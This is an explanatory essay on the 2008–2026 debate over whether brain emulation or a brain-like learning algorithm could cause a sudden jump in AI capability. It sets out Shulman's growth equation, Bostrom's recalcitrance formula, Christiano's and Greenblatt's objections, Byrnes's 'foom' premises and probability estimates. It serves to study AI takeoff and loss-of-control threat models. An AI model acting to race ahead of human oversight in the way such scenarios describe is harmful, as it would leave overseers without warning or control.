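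## The dispute over whether brain research could cause a sudden jump, 2008 to 2026

The designs tested against transformers since 2024 borrowed general ideas about the brain. None came from a full account of how the cortex learns, because nobody has one. Since 2008, forecasters and AI safety researchers have argued about what would happen if somebody found such an account, or copied a whole brain into software without one.

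### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Shulman in 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a single AI project could improve so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Much of the exchange concerned programs that rewrite themselves, but Hanson also considered brain emulation, in which a team would scan one person's brain in fine detail and simulate its cells on a computer. If the simulation worked, it would think and talk like that person, and the team could run as many copies as it had computers for.

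Hanson expected dozens of groups to race to build an emulation once an attempt with a one per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. News that an emulation had worked would draw in enormous investment, so he did not expect the leader to be much more than a year ahead. He thought the leader would then easily cut the cost of its emulations by several orders of magnitude. After that, most gains would come from many small improvements, which rivals would learn about through leaks.

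Hanson's favourite precedent was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He foresaw much of modern computing, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small ones from a large community.

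Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, thought emulation would be different because the product could do the research. Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, described the process with an equation:

growth of s per year = h × e(s)

Here s is the stock of knowledge about emulation, measured in researcher-years. The project's hardware is h, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Each emulation needs less hardware as knowledge grows, so e rises with s.

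If 3,000 engineers took ten years to build the first affordable emulation, they would have done 30,000 researcher-years of work. Three million copies of the emulation would do the same amount in under four days, if a government gave the project enough computers to run them. Shulman thought a government would probably seize the technology and run copies on that scale.

The outcome depends on how quickly e rises. If e doubles whenever knowledge doubles, knowledge grows exponentially, and ten times the hardware makes it double ten times as fast. If e rises faster than that, the growth rate itself keeps rising. But if e soon flattens, as Hanson expected when he said the easy savings would run out, extra hardware only gets the project to the limit sooner. Nobody has ever measured e, because no human emulation exists.

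Hanson also objected that making money from emulations gives a firm no special advantage in research, since anyone with money can pay for research. Shulman answered that only the leading firm could spend its money on emulated researchers, who cost almost nothing. That advantage lasts only while the design stays secret, so the two men kept returning to how long secrets last. Shulman thought a few months of secrecy was ordinary, and at the speeds he assumed, that would be plenty.

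Yudkowsky doubted an earlier step, that engineers could make an emulation thousands of times cheaper without understanding how it worked. He thought anyone who understood it well enough to do that could write a new AI from scratch. If he was right, emulation would lead fairly quickly to AI that uses the brain's methods without copying any particular brain.

### Would scanning and mapping give warning?

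In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for brain emulation that divided the work into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model of its cells, and running the model. Outsiders can follow progress in scanning and in the computing power needed to run the model fairly easily. Computer prices and speeds have been recorded for decades, and scanning has visible milestones, such as the MICrONS map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that. If the largest mapped volume doubled every year, reaching a whole human brain would take about twenty years, and a crash programme would be expensive and hard to hide.

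Translation is much harder to forecast, because a wiring diagram leaves out much of what a simulation needs. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Decades later, researchers were still struggling to turn it into a simulation that behaves like the worm in every respect.

The amount of warning therefore depends on which task researchers finish last. If computing power comes last, the first human emulation will be slow and extremely expensive, and people would have years of warning while chips improve and the price falls. If translation comes last, the scans and computers will already exist, and one discovery about how to read the scans could quickly produce many fast copies. Even then, researchers would almost certainly test the method on a worm, a fly or a mouse first. After a working mouse emulation, people would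 know that a human one might follow, perhaps soon.

Copying multiplies the effect of a jump but does not cause one by itself. AI Impacts points out that any software is easy to copy, and that a new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. This matters more now than in 2008, when an emulated engineer would have had almost no competition from other software. By 2026 much of the world's computing power was already running language models that could do a day's programming, so an emulation would add less.

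### Bostrom and Christiano on the last missing piece

Milestones in brain scanning are a poor guide to when somebody will work out the brain's principles and build an AI around them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the brain gives engineers a template as well as proof that intelligence is possible, so the chance that somebody understands enough of it to build an AI grows with time, although he saw no good way to predict when. He also warned that efforts to emulate the brain might produce brain-inspired AI first, because a team could use a partial understanding long before it could copy a whole brain.

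Bostrom described the speed of an AI's improvement with a rough formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort devoted to improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Most stories about sudden jumps involve a surge in effort, as in Shulman's scenario with large numbers of emulated researchers. Bostrom noted that a fall in recalcitrance could have the same effect. If programmers had everything else ready but took a long time to find one key insight, finding it might immediately take an AI from below human level to far above.

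In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued in "Takeoff speeds" that a sudden jump was unlikely because before anyone built an extremely capable AI, somebody would probably build a slightly worse one, and people would already be using it. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. That would still be very fast, about 19 per cent growth a year, but it would leave people time to notice.

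Christiano said he knew of no really good historical example of a final insight that suddenly made everything work. He said that when an important technology depended on a key insight, people had nearly always found it long before they needed it, or had found a weak version and improved it over many years. The methods with links to the brain fit his description well. Convolutional networks, backpropagation and experience replay were all published about twenty years or more before they contributed to large gains.

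Christiano's argument is weaker where partial versions of a technology are useless, as early aircraft were for crossing the Atlantic. He could reply that people were already flying them for other purposes. So the disagreement is partly about which measure of progress matters.

### The "one algorithm" argument

AI Impacts examined a more general version of Bostrom's scenario. People may discover a simple technology in a few steps, perhaps one, and if the technology is also valuable, each step should bring a lot of progress. So if intelligence comes down to a single algorithm, or nearly does, discovering that algorithm could cause a jump.

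One reason for thinking that intelligence is simple is that evolution seems to have produced human intelligence quickly. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, quotes his related warning that the evolution of intelligent life on Earth does not show that evolution was likely to produce it. Creatures who ask the question will always find themselves on a planet where it happened, however improbable it was. This does not address the fact that few changes separate people from chimpanzees. AI Impacts responds to that point by arguing that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, so a sudden improvement in science need not mean a sudden improvement in whatever evolution was selecting for.

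The main rebuttal is that large jumps are rare even though societies have discovered many simple and valuable things. AI Impacts says it would find the argument compelling if it had strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even compared with other inventions, and if it also learned that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps that earlier searches missed. The history of neural networks offers little support for the second condition. The perceptron's learning rule, weight sharing and attention can each be described on a page, but none of them put machines ten years ahead of a well-measured trend when it first appeared.

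AI Impacts also notes that engineers may already have the one algorithm. In that case, the remaining work would mostly be improving hardware and adjusting the algorithm, and progress should be fairly smooth. The success of scaling since 2018 has made this possibility look more plausible.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Byrnes (2025) makes the most detailed recent argument on the other side in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects a small group to build what he calls brain-like AGI, a general AI that uses the human brain's learning algorithms. He expects superintelligence to follow almost at once, by which he means AI that can figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. His argument has five premises.

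1. The human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and one brain design, barely changed since people lived on the savannah, went on to invent farming, science and computers.
2. Language models lack this algorithm, and no amount of scaling or further training will turn them into superintelligence.
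3. The algorithm needs very little computation. One graphics card of the kind people buy for video games could be enough to train a human-level system from scratch.
4. Almost all the work comes before the new kind of AI does anything impressive. A system that can climb to human understanding by itself can keep climbing with little extra help.
5. Neuroscientists have already written something like 100,000 papers on the details. Once researchers understand the brain in outline, they can look up whatever tricks they are missing. Byrnes calls this a "neuroscience overhang".

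Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. The upper figure is two years of work for fifteen people. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the same stretch takes millions of person-years. Byrnes puts the calendar time between seeming irrelevance and superintelligence at two years at most and possibly zero, because a single training run might pass both points within a week. He thinks takeoff could be this fast even if the AI never works on improving itself.

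These figures describe how little time anyone would have after the new approach began to look important, not when the jump will happen. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the approach was probably 5 to 25 years away.

He says he won't argue for his view of language models in the essay, and he refers readers elsewhere for the computation. One commenter complained that he gave reasons for his least controversial points but relied on intuition for the most controversial ones. That is partly fair, although his argument that the hard work comes before the impressive results can be examined separately from his numbers.

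### The low base rate and the decades of failed attempts

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in lucrative technologies. He offers exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. At the average rate Grace found, a trend would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of a large robust jump from any cause in 25 years.

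Suitcase wheels and baseball bats show that people can overlook a simple idea for decades, although nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to improve suitcases. Nuclear weapons, one of the ten events behind AI Impacts' large robust jumps, are a much better precedent for the size of the jump, but a poor one for a jump that takes only 30 person-years of work. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938, and the first bomb test came in July 1945, after a project that employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Governments on several sides also knew years beforehand that such a bomb might be possible.

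Another objection is that neuroscientists and engineers have looked for the brain's algorithm for decades without finding it. Byrnes agrees that they have failed despite spending billions of dollars, and he hopes they go on failing until somebody knows how to make the result safe. But he argues that their failure shows only that the algorithm is hard to find, not that it is complicated. He gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. It is unproven despite a million-dollar prize, but a proof could still be simple. He also cites the mathematics of cause and effect, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it.

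This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the failures prove that no such algorithm exists, but the failures should still make it seem less likely that somebody will find it soon. How much less likely depends on whether the earlier searchers had a fair chance. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that they did not, because computing had only just become cheap enough. Many more groups can now afford to try, since a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10²³ operations by the commenter's estimate, and these cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030.

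Byrnes's figures weaken this excuse. He thinks a human-level system would need a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10²², which ten Nvidia H100 chips could perform in about three weeks at full speed. DeepMind used more than that on its Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. If he is right, well-funded laboratories have had enough computation for about a decade and have lacked only the idea.

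### Would weaker versions come first?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pressed Christiano's argument in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He said that before anyone has the full algorithm, somebody will have a worse version that needs perhaps a thousand times as much computation as a brain. He predicted that large companies will run this version on their biggest clusters, and that it will automate a good part of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He added that researchers could also combine the early version with language models, which would help make the new trend continuous with the old one.

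Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck let the new AI do impressive things but kept it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. Greenblatt suggests that efficiency could be the bottleneck, because closing a thousandfold gap with the brain would take time.

Both men appealed to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Byrnes took it to show that reaching the level of a skilled person is most of the work, and that going far beyond takes little more. Greenblatt estimated from a related program's results that the step from skilled to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. That would long delay Byrnes's small team, limited to ten chips, but a large laboratory that learned the secret could supply the computation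 immediately with its tens of thousands of chips.

Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful, the brain's method probably consists of many parts that each help on their own. If there are twenty, engineers might build a modest general AI after finding a few and then need years to find the rest. Someone else replied that people copying a finished machine don't have to follow the order in which it developed. Inventors improved the steam engine step by step, but a person who took a modern one apart and copied the pieces might not have a working engine until the last piece was in place.

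Byrnes accepts that the system would work badly before it worked well, but claims that the bad versions would do nothing language models couldn't already do, so almost nobody would care about them. In an interview in early 2026 he compared language models to aeroplanes and brain-like AGI to a rocket. A heat-resistant tile invented for rockets doesn't improve aeroplanes, and its inventor may have nothing to sell. Byrnes's argument is the best reply to Christiano, and it gets stronger as language models improve, because a new approach must then be very good to beat them at anything. It also implies that forecasters should look at small experiments that seem to lead nowhere. The brain-inspired puzzle solvers of 2025 would have been an example, but later tests gave little sign that they improve with scale.

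Greenblatt also cited the history of language models. He said their basic design fits in a guide of about thirty pages, yet making them this good took many years of research. Byrnes did not have an answer ready in the comments, so he studied the question afterward. In July 2026 he added a note to his essay pointing to the result, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He argues that the usual story of a long series of algorithmic improvements is somewhat misleading. To the extent it is true, he says, it reflects language models' dependence on huge amounts of data and computation, which brain-like AGI would not share.

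One of his examples is the cost of matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Training it cost about $43,000 at the time, and by 2026 a small open program could match it for $73. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 8 from better training text, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from code tuned to the chips. An AI that learned from its own experience wouldn't benefit from better text, and cheap experiments would let researchers find the remaining savings quickly. He calls the comparison weak evidence and says he is not an expert on training language models. The comparison weakens Greenblatt's example, but it doesn't establish that the brain's algorithm could be perfected quickly, because nobody has that algorithm to experiment with.

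### Is the cortex really different from today's networks?

If existing networks already do what the cortex does, no large discovery remains to be made. A commenter cited Beren Millidge, a researcher who has worked in both fields and thinks machine learning has already worked out many of the cortex's secrets. The commenter also pointed to networks such as Mamba and RWKV, which process text quite differently from transformers and perform about as well without clearly surpassing them. When several designs perform about equally well, something they share probably limits them, and most of the gains come from scale.

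Byrnes did not reply to this directly. The closest he comes in his essay is to observe that different methods can turn computation into performance at different rates, as LSTMs and transformers did. Another commenter answered more directly that the shared limit may belong to the whole approach. Mamba, RWKV and transformers all learn by backpropagation to predict text written by people. Their similar results are strong evidence of how much the internal layout matters under those conditions, but very weak evidence about a system that learns in some other way, which is what Byrnes has in mind.

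The claim that the cortex uses one uniform algorithm is also open to dispute. Neuroscientists have long noted that different parts of the cortex look alike under a microscope, but cell types and connections vary by region, and neuroscientists disagree about how much this matters. Byrnes himself says there are dozens of competing theories of what the layers do, none of which has led to more than toy simulations. He takes this as a sign that an important discovery is still to come, but we would equally expect it if there were no single algorithm to find.

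### The neuroscience overhang

An overhang fits surprisingly well with Gershman's scepticism about learning from brain data. If nobody can interpret recordings without a theory, 100,000 papers will be hard to use until someone finds the right theory, and many could then become useful at once. In a small precedent, dopamine recordings from Uchida's group gained a new meaning after DeepMind developed distributional reinforcement learning.

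But in that case neuroscientists gained more than engineers did. Existing papers may also lack the measurements an engineer would need, as the MICrONS map does. Someone would also have to find out which biological details improve performance. For example, the normalisation step that AlexNet's designers took from real neurons soon proved unnecessary.

Byrnes could reply that AlexNet was the wrong kind of system, and that the brain's tricks will help only when engineers add each one to the algorithm it evolved with. Nobody can test that yet. It seems safe to make the milder claim that papers already written would save some time, and would save the most if the theory were nearly complete and neuroscientists happened to have measured the missing details.

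### Language models and the Riemann hypothesis

The objection that has gained the most support since 2025 is that language models may reach superintelligence, or come close, before brain research causes a sudden jump. If they do, a later discovery about the brain will not catch the world unprepared. Byrnes flatly rejects the premise that language models will get that far, but he says he could be wrong and encourages others to prepare for that possibility.

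In the 2026 interview, Byrnes pointed out that people invented language, mathematics and industry over thousands of years with no outside help, each generation building on the last. He does not think millions of language models sealed in a box for as long would do the same. He said they can hold new ideas in their working text, but can't keep adding them to their weights in a way that makes them wiser. When a commenter suggested training each model on the best work of the previous one, Byrnes replied that mistakes would become fixed and pile up. He also admitted that, if forced to guess beforehand, he would have underestimated what language models could already do.

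Then, in November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. Part of his example still holds, because the conjecture stayed open for 167 years despite its fame and, from 2000, a large prize. This shows that a valuable result can remain out of reach for a very long time, which is all he needed to answer people who say that somebody would already have found the brain's algorithm if it existed.

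The proof is a bigger problem for his view of what today's AI can contribute. In 2025 Byrnes expected language models to help find the next approach only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. The AI systems that solved famous problems in 2026 grew out of language models and did much more than look things up. This makes it easier to believe that AI, rather than a few people with a good idea, would discover how the cortex learns.

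It does not refute his deeper claim. He had already allowed in the interview that a language model might come up with one new mathematical concept if existing knowledge came close to it, but he doubted that it could then spend months building a field on that concept. Proving a single old conjecture doesn't test this, and a much better test would be a series of new theories, each building on the last. Mathematics is also a favourable case for AI because a computer can check a finished proof. Nobody can state the question "how does the cortex learn?" as precisely as a conjecture, but engineers could test a proposed answer by building it and seeing whether it learned.

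If AI can make this kind of discovery, a jump is still possible but would probably happen differently. The algorithm might arrive sooner than Byrnes's 5 to 25 years. It would also be more likely to appear in a laboratory with a great deal of AI and hardware, where a government could at least know whom to ask. Byrnes has said he isn't sure he cares who finds it, because the dangerous period starts after the discovery either way.

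### What Marblestone thinks is missing

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, also thinks AI lacks something important from the brain, but he looks for much of it in the goals that guide the brain's learning. In 2016 he, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that the brain, like an artificial network, learns by minimising errors, or costs. They suggested that it uses many different costs, which vary from one area to another and change as a child develops. Most artificial networks minimise a single simple cost, such as the error in predicting the next word.

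Marblestone returned to this in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in December 2025. He suggested that much of the knowledge evolution built into the brain may lie in its costs and rewards rather than in its learning algorithm. He drew on Byrnes's distinction between a part of the brain that learns, which includes the cortex, and a part that steers, which includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The steering part might make a child flinch at something small that scuttles. The learning part learns what predicts the flinch, and eventually the word "spider" is enough to cause unease. A crude inborn reaction can thus guide the learning of ideas that did not exist when the reaction evolved.

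He also suggested that the cortex can predict any part of its experience from any other part, such as a sound from a sight or an earlier event from a later one. A language model learns mainly to predict what comes next. More detailed maps of the brain might show whether he is right on either point, and Marblestone has argued for spending far more on them.

His two suggestions have different implications for a sudden jump. If AI mainly lacks a long list of rewards that evolution accumulated piece by piece, engineers could probably add them to existing systems the same way, and progress would look gradual. One flexible rule for prediction would be closer to the single discovery Byrnes has in mind. Byrnes cares a great deal about the brain's rewards, but mostly because they might explain why people are kind to one another. He said in the 2026 interview that brain-like AGI would need only ordinary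 reinforcement learning, combined with a better way of learning about the world, to be powerful.

### How likely a jump is, and how large it would be

People who disagree about a brain-inspired jump are often answering different questions. Byrnes's full scenario requires that a compact algorithm exists, that somebody finds it before language models make it unimportant, that it runs on little hardware, that early versions look useless, and that the last steps are quick. If each of these five conditions has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a 33 per cent chance; at 50 per cent each, it has a 3 per cent chance. Modest differences of opinion about each condition can therefore lead one person to take the scenario seriously and another to almost dismiss it.

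In his comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt gave separate estimates for different kinds of jumps. These estimates cover discoveries from any source, so the figures for brain research alone would be lower.

| Event | Greenblatt's estimate, 2025 |
|---|---|
| A small team with fewer than 32 H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI | About 3% |
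| A sudden advance worth at least two years of progress, before AI can do all AI research itself | About 10% |
| The same, at any time before AI is far beyond human ability | About 20% |

He called the 3 per cent figure unstable and said he would raise it slightly out of respect for people who disagree. Byrnes thinks the most likely outcome is that a small group will reach superintelligence in a world much like today's.

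The rapid growth of ordinary AI shrinks any lead that brain research could give, because the size of a jump is measured in years of progress at the usual rate. The same discovery would count as a much larger jump in a slower field. Greenblatt treats two years of AI progress as roughly equal to a 400-fold increase in effective computation, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, or about 20-fold a year. At this pace, a discovery that made AI a thousand times more efficient would put its owner 2.3 years ahead, and a million-fold gain would put it 4.6 years ahead. Reaching AI Impacts' ten-year threshold would take a gain of about ten trillion-fold.

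Byrnes would reject this conversion. If language models can never do what brains do, no number of years of scaling would match the discovery, and the jump would have no upper limit. Greenblatt partly agrees, saying the conversion may mean little if current methods have limits that more computation can't remove. The dispute over the size of the jump is therefore largely the earlier dispute over language models, and each new thing they learn to do leaves less for a brain-like system to add.

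Even a lead of a year or two could be dangerous if it came without warning. Anthropic could restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview because a single company had the model and knew what it could do. If Byrnes is right about the hardware, tens of thousands of groups could train the new kind of AI once the method was known, so the first group would not keep its lead for long.
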